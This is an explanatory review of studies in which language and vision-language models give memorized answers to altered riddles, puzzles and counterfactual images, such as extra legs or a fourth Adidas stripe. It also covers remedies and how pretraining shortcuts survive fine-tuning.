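In a well-known riddle from the 1970s, a boy is in a car accident with his father and goes to hospital, where the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The surgeon is the boy's mother, but many people miss this because they picture a man.

In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Soffer, Sorin and colleagues changed the riddle to state outright that the boy's father was the surgeon. Some commercial models still answered that the surgeon must be the boy's mother, according to Mount Sinai, the New York health system whose researchers led the study.

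The training data probably explains this error. On the web, this story nearly always ends with "mother", and almost all of the altered prompt still fits that ending, except the statement about the father. A model that relies on the prompt's overall resemblance to the familiar story is taking a shortcut that leads it to "mother".

People often use the original riddle to reveal gender bias, but the altered one is a poor test of it. The answer "mother" results from a failure to use the information in the prompt, and hardly reflects an assumption that surgeons are men.

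The researchers also altered familiar cases from medical ethics. In one, religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child's life. When the researchers wrote that the parents had already consented, many models still recommended overriding their refusal.

*MedEinst* (2026) tested models on similarly misleading medical cases, which suggest a common diagnosis but contain subtle evidence against it. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly gave the common diagnosis in 60.9% of cases, more often than some less capable models, and larger models were not reliably more robust. Recognizing a subtle clinical clue takes medical skill, so these errors are weaker evidence of memorization than the answer "mother" to the surgeon puzzle.

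### Earlier tests with unfamiliar variants

The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse, had already revealed a similar failure. In its "memo trap" task, models had to give a famous quotation a new ending, but larger models were more likely to give the familiar one.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues tested language models on ordinary tasks and unusual variants of them, and the models did worse on the variants. One variant was addition in base nine, where 27 + 35 is 63 instead of 62. A model that answers 62 has probably defaulted to base ten, though another wrong answer, such as 58, may mean only that the model is bad at base nine.

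*Embers of Autoregression*, by McCoy and colleagues, offers a more general explanation. According to the summary in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025), a model's accuracy depends heavily on how likely a task's wording, input and output are to appear in the training data. A model could therefore fail on an unusual variant because its training data contained few similar examples, even if no memorized answer interferes.

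### Famous puzzles made easy

Malek and colleagues at Google DeepMind dealt with this problem by making the variants easier than the originals. They collected 97 famous puzzles and made the smallest change to each that would make its answer obvious.

One puzzle begins with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colors meet, both turn the third color. Can they all end up the same color? Each meeting removes one chameleon from two of the colors and adds two to the third, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by three. For all the chameleons to be one color, the other two counts must both reach zero, which is possible only if their difference was a multiple of three at the start. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, none of which is a multiple of three, so the answer is no.

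The easy version starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings all 47 are maroon. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered yes, but it used the argument about multiples of three and never described this pairing. Its argument ruled out the other two colors but didn't show that the chameleons could all become maroon.

All ten models in the main comparison did worse on the easy versions. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 79.4% to 17.5%, and OpenAI's o3, the best on the easy versions, fell from 87.6% to 74.2%. Human graders found steps or assumptions carried over from the original puzzle in 80 of Gemini 1.5 Pro's 97 solutions and 38 of o1's. In 22 cases, o1 gave a wrong answer with a solution almost identical to the original puzzle's.

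An easy question can still confuse a model for reasons unrelated to memory, such as awkward wording. As a further control, the researchers rewrote 64 of the easy puzzles with new settings but the same logic. The chameleons, for example, became football fans who switch teams. The table shows accuracy on these 64 puzzles.

| Model | Original | Easy version | Easy version, new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
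| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67% | 53% | 70% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

Every model did better when the puzzle no longer looked like the famous one, so the familiar text caused at least some of the errors. The new setting removed the whole drop for Gemini 2.0 Flash but recovered only 9 of the 27 points o1 had lost. The remaining errors may have other causes, or o1 may have matched the puzzle to the famous one despite the new setting.

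### Riddles without a trick

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each. In one of the original riddles, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so the horse's name no longer matters.

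Nine models answered each question ten times without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. They averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. Although the researchers accepted unintended answers that made logical sense, 90.8% of the errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick where none was needed.

To test whether these errors were linked to memorization, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original (an odds ratio of 1.43, where 1 would mean no link) and the less likely it was to solve the altered version (0.76). If the altered riddles were simply harder, memorizing the originals should not have made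 models worse at them.

Results varied widely even among models new in 2026. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell from 98.8% on the original riddles to 30.1% on the altered ones, and GPT-5.4's fell from 91.1% to 43.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro looked for a trick in only 3.4% of the altered riddles and had the smallest drop, with 91% accuracy over both kinds. Models can therefore avoid this failure without extended reasoning, although the study doesn't show what Google did differently.

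*Reasoning or Memorization* (2026), a study of Chinese riddles, links the effect to the language of the training data. It compared models' accuracy on familiar and new xiehouyu, two-part sayings in which the first part describes a scene and the second gives its meaning, often through a pun. Leading Chinese models were on average 23.6 points more accurate on the familiar sayings, and the largest gap was 38.6 points. For models trained mainly on English, the gap was less than 10 points.

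The larger gap for Chinese models suggests that they had memorized more of the familiar sayings, probably because they had trained on more Chinese text. If the new sayings were just harder, both groups should have had similar gaps. Memorizing familiar sayings didn't necessarily make the Chinese models bad at new ones, and one of them, Kimi 2.5, reached very high accuracy.

### Does longer reasoning help?

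Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to detect a change to the puzzle, but also more chances to wrongly reject the obvious answer. Studies from 2025 found evidence of both effects.

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles for *PHANTOM RECALL*. OpenAI's o3, which reasons before answering, got 59.7% right, against 29.5% for GPT-4o, which does not. o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed and missed only three that GPT-4o solved. But they are different models, so the reasoning may not account for all of the difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 58.4% right, against 48.3% for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

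*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares more closely matched models. Some pairs are the same model with extended reasoning turned on and off, and the others are an ordinary model and a related reasoning model. The table gives accuracy on 80 questions based on ten puzzles that the researchers had made trivial.

| Model or pair | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
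|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 54.0% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 30.2% | 38.4% |

In one question, a pair of rabbits is permanently infertile, so the number of rabbits never changes. A reasoning model rejected this reading as trivial, interpreted the infertility as temporary, and reverted to the famous puzzle in which the number of rabbits follows the Fibonacci sequence.

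To follow such drift on altered math problems, Jang and colleagues divided each solution into $p$ paragraphs and turned each paragraph into a vector $r_i$. They then compared it with the vectors of the original solution, $r_{\text{orig}}$, and the correct solution to the altered problem, $r_{\text{mod}}$. The contamination ratio is

$$S=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\mathbf 1\left[\cos(r_i,r_{\text{orig}})>\cos(r_i,r_{\text{mod}})\right],$$

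the share of paragraphs that are closer to the original solution. Up to about 40%, the ratio had little effect on accuracy, but above that, accuracy fell sharply. In wrong solutions, the later paragraphs tended to resemble the original more than the earlier ones did.

Cutting Qwen3-32B's reasoning short raised its accuracy on altered competition problems from 29.6% to 51.5%, but lowered its accuracy on the original problems from 72.8% to 28.7%. Developers therefore can't fix this failure just by shortening a model's reasoning.

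These comparisons are better evidence about the effect of reasoning than the one between o3 and GPT-4o, although they cover only ten puzzles. They suggest that the effect depends on how a model learned to reason, since Gemini 2.5 Flash lost almost nothing and the Qwen3 models lost about 30 points. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for the reasoning models of 2026.

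### Could the model suspect a typing error?

A model might reasonably treat an altered puzzle as a misquotation of a famous one. The easy chameleon puzzle differs from the original by a single digit. If 1% of people who copy the puzzle mistype a number and 0.1% change one on purpose, ten out of eleven altered versions are mistakes.

Reasoning models do sometimes argue this way. When Jang and colleagues wrote that a question was *not* a Tower of Hanoi problem, a model treated the "not" as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi anyway.

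The researchers tested the objection by adding a note that the problem contained no typos and that the model must follow the instructions as written. With three versions of this note, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the altered competition problems rose from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.7%. Some failures may therefore have occurred because the model treated the changes as typos, but most failures remained. The test used only 34 problems, so chance could account for the smaller gains.

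The objection is also more plausible for some changes than for others. A typing error would not add a whole statement that the boy's father is the surgeon. A model can also point out a possible mistake and answer both versions, but some of the solutions that Malek and colleagues examined repeated the original without mentioning any difference.

### Do people make the same slip?

Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) gives a similar example, a question that calls the cartoon dog Snoopy a cat. People are more likely to notice the error if the question calls him a mouse, which suggests they accept a word when it roughly matches what they remember.

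Early language models made this mistake too. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) asked models which famous artist designed the Sagrada Familia in Madrid. The church is in Barcelona, and the expected mistake is to name Antoni Gaudí without correcting the city. A version of GPT-3 made this kind of mistake on 72% of such questions. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* reports that these human-like biases disappeared in ChatGPT, so models had largely stopped making this older mistake while they still failed on altered puzzles.

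Fascendini and colleagues gave their riddles to 100 adults, who showed the opposite pattern from the models. They got 50.5% of the real riddles right and 80.5% of the altered ones, so the altered questions were easy enough to understand, even though it is odd to ask "How is this possible?" about a man who arrives on Sunday and leaves on Monday.

The comparison with human participants doesn't show that people are better at resisting a memorized answer. Participants already knew the riddle in only 8 of 600 trials, and the researchers excluded those answers, so the rest had little to resist. A fairer comparison would use people who know the original puzzles by heart, just as nearly everyone who falls for the Moses illusion knows about Noah.

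Unlike people, who typically overlook the wrong word, reasoning models may notice a change to a puzzle and still answer incorrectly. Jang and colleagues used another language model to check whether the first 15 paragraphs of each solution reflected the altered condition. For Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning, 96.3% of solutions did, but only 38.3% of those reached the right answer.

### Familiar words with new meanings

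Familiar associations can also weaken a correct answer without changing it. Wang (2026) studied this in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* with a method based on the Stroop task, in which people name the ink color of a word that names a different color. In Wang's version, the prompt gives a familiar word a new meaning. For example, a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", and the model must complete "a word related to 'doctor' is" using only that glossary. The right answer is then "forest", though "hospital" fits the ordinary meaning of "doctor".

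For each prompt $x$, Wang measured how strongly the model preferred the right answer $t$ to the familiar one $d$:

$$S(x)=\log P(t\mid x)-\log P(d\mid x).$$

A control prompt replaced "doctor" with a word that has no strong link to either answer, such as "class". The interference is the average preference in the control prompts minus the preference in the conflict prompt,

$$\Delta=\overline{S}(x_{\text{neutral}})-S(x_{\text{conflict}}).$$

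In a small Gemma model, $S$ was 8.03 with "doctor" and averaged 16.64 with the neutral words, an interference of 8.61. With "doctor", the model still gave "forest" about 3,000 times the probability of "hospital", but with a neutral word the ratio was about 17 million. An accuracy test would have missed this difference because the model favored "forest" in both cases. A lack of skill can't explain the interference, because the neutral words also require the model to follow the same kind of definition and choose between the same two answers.

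Wang tested 176 words in four kinds of prompt on 11 open models with 1 to 9 billion weights. Average interference was positive in every model, ranging from 1.31 to 2.71. It was smallest when a word took on its opposite meaning (1.16) and largest when it took on an arbitrary one, such as "doctor" meaning "forest" (3.97). Except with opposites, interference was stronger when the model more strongly favored the familiar answer when given no definition. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions showed less interference, whereas larger models did worse on the memo trap.

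To find out what the conflict changes inside a model, Wang copied internal states from the control prompt into the conflict prompt. The experiment used five of the smaller models and only words redefined as their opposites, such as "small" for "big". Copying the states at the redefined word, its new meaning and the later use of the word restored between 92% and 106% of the lost preference.

Wang then replaced the state for the new meaning with one from an unrelated item and kept the other two. The familiar answer still became less likely, but the right answer's likelihood fell even more, so the preference for the right answer did not recover. These models therefore had to keep the word linked to its new meaning as well as suppress the familiar association.

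## Assistants that count what they expect to see

Vision-language assistants can make the same kind of mistake with pictures that language models make with altered puzzles. They recognize a familiar subject and report what is usually true of it. Researchers test for this with counterfactual images, which they edit to contradict the usual facts, for example by giving a dog a fifth leg. Counting questions suit these tests because each has one right answer, and researchers know in advance which wrong answer a model would give from memory.

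### A fourth stripe on an Adidas shoe

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) introduced VLMBias, a test with seven kinds of image. For the animal images, OpenAI's o4-mini listed 100 well-known species, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash drew each one from the side and then added a leg. The researchers kept only the pictures that clearly showed the extra leg, which left 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals.

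Image generators also added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo on shoes and changed the badges of three makes of car. This took repeated attempts, because Gemini often drew the usual four rings when asked for an Audi with five. Code generated the flags, chess positions, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids.

Earlier tests often put a false statement in the question, for example by asking whether the mouse was smaller than the cat when the picture showed the opposite. The wording could therefore cause a wrong answer. VLMBias used neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

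Five assistants (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) correctly answered every question about 66 unaltered images. On the main test, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers matched the expected wrong one.

| Kind of image | Correct | Expected wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Animal legs | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Logos | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| Flags | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Chess pieces | 26.3% | 67.9% |
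| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Optical illusions | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| Patterned grids | 22.4% | 43.5% |

The last two rows measure something different from the rest. The illusion questions had yes-or-no answers, and half the illusions were unaltered, so 50.9% is about what guessing would give. The grids had an invented pattern, so the expected wrong answer came from the neighboring cells, not from anything on the web. For the five kinds of familiar subject, average accuracy was 9.2%, and the usual answer made up 87.5% of replies.

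The pictures are not hard for people. In a separate study with 78 participants, those who saw an altered animal for two seconds counted its legs correctly 93.75% of the time. Even at a fifth of a second, accuracy was 50%. GPT-5, which the researchers tested later, scored 30.7% across all seven kinds of image. It scored 84.7% on chess pieces but counted legs correctly only 4.8% of the time.

### Expectation or poor counting?

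A model can score perfectly on unaltered images without being able to count, because it can answer that a puma has four legs without using the image to count them. Some of the VLMBias questions would also be difficult even if the model had no misleading expectation. For example, a Go board has 19 lines in each direction, and the altered boards had one more or one fewer.

Another problem is that every altered mammal had five legs, only one more than normal, so a model could answer "four" from memory or because it missed a leg when counting.

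Vo and colleagues also tested the models without the original backgrounds, cutting the relevant objects out of the photographs and removing or substantially changing the surroundings in the drawn images. Average accuracy rose by 21.1 points, to 38.1%, and the share of replies giving the usual but wrong count fell from 75.7% to 35.1%, so the surroundings had encouraged that answer. But other wrong answers rose from about 7% to 27%. Roughly half of the replies that moved away from the usual answer became different mistakes, so the models evidently had trouble counting as well.

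*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) reduced this difficulty by using mostly small numbers. The test has 554 pairs of images covering 379 subjects, from parrots to cottages. For each pair, Google's image model Nano-Banana made an ordinary picture and then changed the number of one part, keeping the rest of the scene the same. Some changes were large, such as giving a giraffe five heads. People checked every pair.

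The models chose from four numbers, which always included the true count and the usual count. Across 16 models, average accuracy was 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 96.9% to 47.5%. The 31-billion-parameter version of the open model Gemma 4 reached 64.6% on the altered pictures, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored below the best open models.

People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. These scores are based on the majority vote of 25 people per image, all of whom had passed a trial that included altered pictures, so a typical individual would probably do somewhat worse. Even so, the 48-point gap between people and models is far too large for unclear images to explain.

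However, the main test had reasoning turned off and limited each answer to 128 tokens, so it doesn't show how well GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5 would do with time to reason.

The wrong answers help separate expectation from poor counting. On the altered pictures, the models gave the usual number in 39.1% of cases and some other wrong number in 11.4%. The usual number therefore accounted for

$$\frac{39.1}{39.1+11.4}\approx 77\%$$

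of all errors. A model that picked at random among the three wrong options would choose it only a third of the time. A model that was merely bad at counting would tend to pick numbers close to the true one, and would rarely give a five-headed giraffe one head. The result doesn't depend on offering the usual number as an option, either. When the models had to supply a number themselves, it still made up about 74% of errors.

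Poor counting also contributed to the errors. Accuracy on altered pictures fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more. This may help explain why models did much better on CounterCount's flags (78%) than on VLMBias's (9.3%). CounterCount includes edits such as a second red circle on the Japanese flag, while VLMBias added or removed a single star or stripe, often among many others. The two studies also used different models, so the comparison is rough.

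### Missing legs and extra tails

Models gave the usual number for 64% to 67% of pictures with parts removed, but only 22% to 36% of pictures with parts added. These ranges cover edits of different sizes, so the size of the change doesn't explain the difference.

Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that missing parts are easier to overlook than extra ones, and that models fill them in from memory. An extra tail visibly contradicts the expected number, but to establish that a leg is missing, the model has to check the whole animal.

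Models may also learn from ordinary photographs to fill in missing parts. If a dog in a photo appears to have three legs, the fourth is usually hidden behind another, so "four" is the correct answer when someone asks how many legs the dog has. A model that has learned this would count correctly in most photographs, but not in one where a leg has been edited out.

Models can also miss added parts, such as the fifth leg on mammals in VLMBias. A fifth leg is probably harder to notice than a second tail.

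### Does the expectation come from words or pictures?

Vo and colleagues attribute much of the problem to knowledge that the language model learned from text. To test this, they printed the subject's name above each picture, for example "Adidas" above the altered shoe. Accuracy fell by 4.5 points on average, and by more than 6 points for o3 and o4-mini. The name was correct and did not state a number, so it could lower accuracy only by strengthening an association or by distracting the model.

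Putting the name in the question, as in "the left Nike shoe" instead of "the left shoe", lowered the average accuracy of Sonnet 3.7 and o4-mini by 4.75 points. More than half of that drop came from the chess pieces, where accuracy fell from 26.6% to 9.0%. Accuracy on the animals stayed at 0.09%, which was already too low to fall much.

Alzahrani and colleagues made the opposite change, replacing specific names in their questions with general ones, so that "this parrot" became "this animal". Averaged over 16 models, accuracy and the share of usual answers hardly changed. They concluded that the knowledge could not come from language alone and must originate on the visual side.

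The two results are compatible. If a model can recognize the parrot in the picture, leaving out the word "parrot" should make little difference because the word adds no information. The name can strengthen the model's expectation when the subject is harder to identify or the model is less sure of it.

CounterCount's experiment is good evidence that recognizing a picture is enough to trigger the usual answer, but weaker evidence about where the model learned that answer. A model that recognizes a parrot could have learned that parrots have two legs from text or from pictures of parrots. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the training data, which neither study did.

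### What the model registers but doesn't use

To find out whether the image encoder or the language model caused the miscounts, Vo and colleagues trained linear probes on the internal states of a small version of the assistant LLaVA-OneVision, whose language model has 0.5 billion weights. The probes' task was to tell four-legged mammals from five-legged ones.

| Where the probe read the states | Four or five legs | Four or five rectangles |
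|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | 95.3% | 99.4% |
| After the connecting layer | 91.2% | 98.4% |
| Last layer of the language model | 89.1% | 100.0% |
| The assistant's own answers | 49.7% | 65.5% |

The assistant answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals, although its last layer contained enough information for a probe to identify most of them. Memory isn't the whole explanation, because the assistant also did poorly on the rectangles, which have no usual number. The probes may also overstate what the encoder captures, because if only the five-legged pictures were edited, a probe could partly rely on traces of the editing.

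Alzahrani and colleagues measured how much attention two models gave to the parts they had to count. Correct answers came with 35.2% more attention to those parts in Qwen3-VL-8B and 19.6% more in Gemma-3-4B. This correlation doesn't show that the extra attention caused the correct answers, since some pictures may both be easier to count from and draw more attention to the relevant parts.

They therefore increased the attention directly. Their method multiplies a head's weights on the counted parts by a factor $\alpha$ and rescales all the weights to add up to one. If the head originally gave those parts a share $a$ of its attention, the new share is

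$$a'=\frac{\alpha a}{\alpha a+1-a}.$$

With $a=0.1$ and $\alpha=3$, the share rises from 10% to 25%. Accuracy on the altered pictures improved in all 14 open models, but by only 3.3 points on average. Paying more attention to the right place evidently isn't enough to ensure a correct count. In VLMBias, another model attended strongly to all five rings of an altered Audi badge and still answered "four".

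In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the input that support the usual answer. They used the logit lens and a related method to translate each position in the image into words. In a picture of a three-legged peacock, some positions translated to "peacock" and others to "leg". The researchers then hid the positions that identified the animal while the model produced its answer.

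On a mix of ordinary and altered animals, hiding selected positions raised counting accuracy by 14.2 points in Qwen3-VL-32B and from 40.9% to 58.8% in Gemma-4-31B. Hiding the same number of random positions helped less, so recognizing the subject seems to cause some of the errors. This is consistent with the effect of removing backgrounds in VLMBias.

### Why a blue strawberry gives a different result

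In other tests, the picture overrides memory. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, tested five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters on pictures of recolored objects, such as a blue strawberry. The models nearly always named the color in the picture correctly, but when asked what color a strawberry *usually* is, they often answered "blue". Accuracy on the question about the usual color was 17.7% to 55.7%, compared with more than 90% when the picture showed the normal color.

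To find out which attention heads determine the answer, the researchers ran each model on the same picture with both questions. They copied the output of one head at a time from one run into the other and measured how much the answer shifted. Only 2.5% to 4.8% of heads had a strong effect, and most of these were in the second half of the network.

Lietzow and colleagues then switched off the heads that promoted the shift. Answers from memory changed in 68% to 96% of cases, while answers from the picture changed in only 0.8% to 7.5%. They concluded that these models answer from the picture by default and need a small set of heads to answer from memory.

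The asymmetry may partly reflect the wording of the questions, since the selected heads could be the ones that respond to the word "usually". When the researchers kept the question the same and varied the picture, they found a largely overlapping set of heads. Switching off these heads changed between 1.8% and 40.6% of the picture-based answers, depending on the model. The original pattern also appeared with other strange images, such as a snowplow clearing sand, but each model had only 17 to 33 usable images.

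This seems to contradict the counting studies, in which models gave the usual answer even though the question was about the picture. The difference may arise because models answer from memory when the visual evidence is weak. Color covers most of an object and is visible at a glance, whereas counting requires a model to find several parts and keep track of them.

Lietzow and colleagues analyzed only cases in which the model had answered both questions correctly, so their results can't explain why a model fails to report what is in the picture. Switching off the same heads while a model counts legs would show whether those heads also cause such failures, but the study did not include counting.

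### How much the remedies help

Some remedies improve accuracy on altered images much more than others. The results come from different models and images, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Remedy | Test | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the background | VLMBias, 5 assistants | +21.1 |
| Blurring everything except the counted parts | CounterCount, 16 models | +4.3 |
| Warning that some images are altered | CounterCount, 16 models | +4.3 |
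| Asking the model to double-check | VLMBias, 5 assistants | +2.7 |
| Telling it not to rely on prior knowledge | VLMBias, 5 assistants | +1.9 |
| Turning on reasoning | CounterCount, 4 open models | +3.8 |
| Increasing attention to the counted parts | CounterCount, 14 open models | +3.3 |
| Giving 16 worked examples | Leg counting, Qwen3-VL-32B | +32.6 |
| Adding a zoomed view | PriVE-Bench counting, 8 models | −3.1 |

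Blurring may have helped less than removing the background because the parts left sharp still reveal the subject. For example, a bird's leg is recognizable even when the rest of the bird is blurred.

Even explicit warnings had only a modest effect. Alzahrani and colleagues told the models that some images were digitally altered and that they should count only what they saw. The models' average accuracy reached 53.8%. The same warning left people's accuracy almost unchanged, at 97.8%, presumably because they were already counting.

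The evidence about reasoning is limited. The CounterCount figure comes from a single run of each of four open models. In VLMBias, accuracy rose to about 40% as reasoning got longer, then fell. This doesn't show that longer reasoning caused the drop, because models may reason longer on harder questions.

The figure for attention is an upper estimate because Alzahrani and colleagues tried 12 settings for each model on the same pictures and reported the best result. The method also requires someone to mark the parts to be counted, which is hard for a user to do without counting them.

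Studies have found different effects of model size. In VLMBias, the share of expected wrong answers was 52.6% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL and 67.9% for the 72-billion-parameter version, and Pixtral showed a similar rise. In CounterCount, larger models generally gave fewer usual answers, except in the Gemma 3 family. Most of CounterCount's models are newer, so changes in training may explain the difference.

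### Learning from examples in the prompt

Worked examples, each a picture with a question and the correct answer, produced the largest gains. Wang and colleagues tested up to 32 of them on five tasks, including counting legs and naming the shapes of altered traffic signs. Where possible, half the pictures were ordinary and half altered, and every answer appeared equally often, so a model could not succeed by repeating the most common one.

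With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL-235B's accuracy rose by 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 points on ordinary ones. If the examples had only taught the answer format, accuracy on both kinds of picture should have risen by similar amounts. The researchers also measured attention in four smaller Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 models and found that the examples shifted it from positions that identified the subject to positions that showed the right answer. Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy on recolored animals rose by 15.3 points, so memory can interfere with answers about color too.

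Smaller models gained less. They also did about as well when the researchers shuffled the answers in the examples, which suggests they were hardly using the content.

Vo and colleagues' results on giving models examples are mixed, although they reported that examples don't help. One four-legged and one five-legged example raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the altered animals from 9.5% to 25.3%. A hint that the new animal had an unusual number of legs raised it to 60.8%, though the hint also reveals that the usual answer is wrong.

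With the same hint and examples, o4-mini gave the usual answer in only 13.0% of cases, down from 97.3%, but its accuracy was still just 8.3% because most of its answers were now other wrong numbers. Avoiding the usual answer was evidently not enough for this model to count the legs correctly.

The gain in counting also has a cost. With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL-32B gained 32.6 points on altered animals but lost 7.0 on ordinary ones. If a share $p$ of the pictures is unusual, the examples improve overall accuracy only when

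$$32.6\,p>7.0\,(1-p),$$

which means that $p$ must exceed about 18%. The threshold is about the same for the 235-billion-weight version. Five-legged dogs are far rarer than that in most collections of photographs, so adding such examples to every prompt would usually do more harm than good. They make more sense for a task such as inspecting damaged goods, where unusual numbers of parts are common.

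Examples also can't give a model an ability it lacks. Wang and colleagues tested counting with groups of 8 to 16 simple shapes, which have no usual number. The examples raised accuracy for some numbers and lowered it for others, including 10 and 15.

### Crops, zooms and pointing

Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, tested whether a closer view helps an assistant notice details such as an extra leg. They used PriVE-Bench, a set of ordinary and altered images in five areas, including counting, missing parts of objects and brain scans. They paired each altered image with a crop or an enlarged view of the relevant region, without text that gave away the answer. The prompts stated the usual fact before asking the question, which made the test harder than a neutral question would have.

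Zoomed views raised Claude Sonnet 4's average accuracy by 11.8 points, and crops raised GPT-5's by 4.5. Both views lowered accuracy for five of the six open models. Crops helped most with everyday objects, raising accuracy by 4.4 points on average. Neither view helped with counting, probably because a model still has to count the parts after finding them.

In the brain scans, the researchers replaced the tumor region with the same region from a different type of MRI scan. Zooming in made the models 5.3 points more accurate at judging whether the two matched, but also increased vague or unusable answers by 5.2 points.

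In these results, someone else had already located the right region, but an assistant working alone must also decide to look. On VLMBias, o4-mini's accuracy was 25.1% with access to image tools and 23.2% without it. When it had the tools, it used them on only 29.7% of questions. It scored 51.6% on those questions, but they may have been easier.

Showing the ordinary and altered pictures together had mixed results. In VLMBias, the five assistants correctly said that two animals had different numbers of legs only 11.8% of the time. In PriVE-Bench, a second picture raised the average accuracy of seven of the eight models, and GPT-5 improved by 7.8 points.

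Models trained to point at objects do much better at counting legs. Moondream, which has only 2 billion parameters, returns a list of coordinates, and Vo and colleagues took the length of the list as its answer. It was right about 74.4% of the altered animals. Molmo-72B, which points in only some of its answers, scored 48.9% overall and 90.1% when it pointed. It pointed more often when the prompt began with "Count" than with "How many".

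Pointing was less useful for small details. Moondream scored 16.9% on the altered logos, and Molmo-72B only 9.2%.

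## Whether inherited shortcuts survive fine-tuning

People rarely have enough data to train a large model for their own task, so they often fine-tune a pretrained model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Suppose a model learned in pretraining to associate snow with polar bears, and a zoo fine-tunes it on photos of bears with no snow in them. None of these photos show the model a case where relying on snow gives the wrong answer, so it may still use the shortcut when snow appears.

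### Why a missing cue is not enough

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain the problem with a linear classifier, which gives an input $x$ the score $w\cdot x$. For an example with label $y$ (0 or 1), one training step changes the weights by

$$\Delta w=\eta\,\bigl(y-\sigma(w\cdot x)\bigr)\,x,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability. Every change is a multiple of a training example. If none of the examples contains the cue, the weight on the cue never changes.

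Suppose a classifier's three inputs measure fur, ears and a yellow square, and their pretrained weights are 1, 1 and 3. If no fine-tuning picture has a yellow square, the square's weight stays at 3, and a square in a later picture still adds 3 to the score. If squares were equally common in both classes of fine-tuning pictures, relying on them would cause errors, and training would reduce the weight.

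Training a deep network on pictures without the cue can still change layers that respond to it, so the argument shows only that a shortcut could survive.

### A yellow square on pictures of dogs

To test whether shortcuts survive fine-tuning, Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet and trained ResNet-18, a small image network, on the modified dataset. They then fine-tuned it on other image collections, such as CIFAR-10, that contained no squares. They used both fixed-feature fine-tuning, which trains only a new last layer, and full fine-tuning, which updates every weight.

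They measured how often adding the square to a correctly classified picture made the model get it wrong,

$$P\bigl(C(T(x))\neq y \mid C(x)=y\bigr),$$

where $C$ is the classifier and $T$ adds the square. Since a square can also cause errors by hiding part of the picture, they compared the result with that of a model pretrained on unaltered ImageNet.

With fixed features, the model with the planted shortcut was more sensitive to the square on every new task. Full fine-tuning weakened the effect but did not remove it. In the CIFAR-10 test, full fine-tuning left less of the shortcut in other network designs than in ResNet-18. Putting the square on more dog pictures made the pretrained model more sensitive to it but had no clear effect on the fine-tuned models.

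The researchers then added squares at random to the fine-tuning pictures of every class. This removed the shortcut when they fine-tuned the whole model, but only part of it when they kept the features fixed.

Some shortcuts that nobody had planted also survived fine-tuning. ImageNet models associate a chain-link pattern with fences and a yellow disc with tennis balls. After the models were fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, which has neither class, adding one of these patterns to the test images pushed their predictions towards particular classes. Networks trained only on CIFAR-10 were not affected. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a large fine-tuning set doesn't necessarily remove a shortcut if the cue is missing from the set.

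### Changing the fine-tuning data

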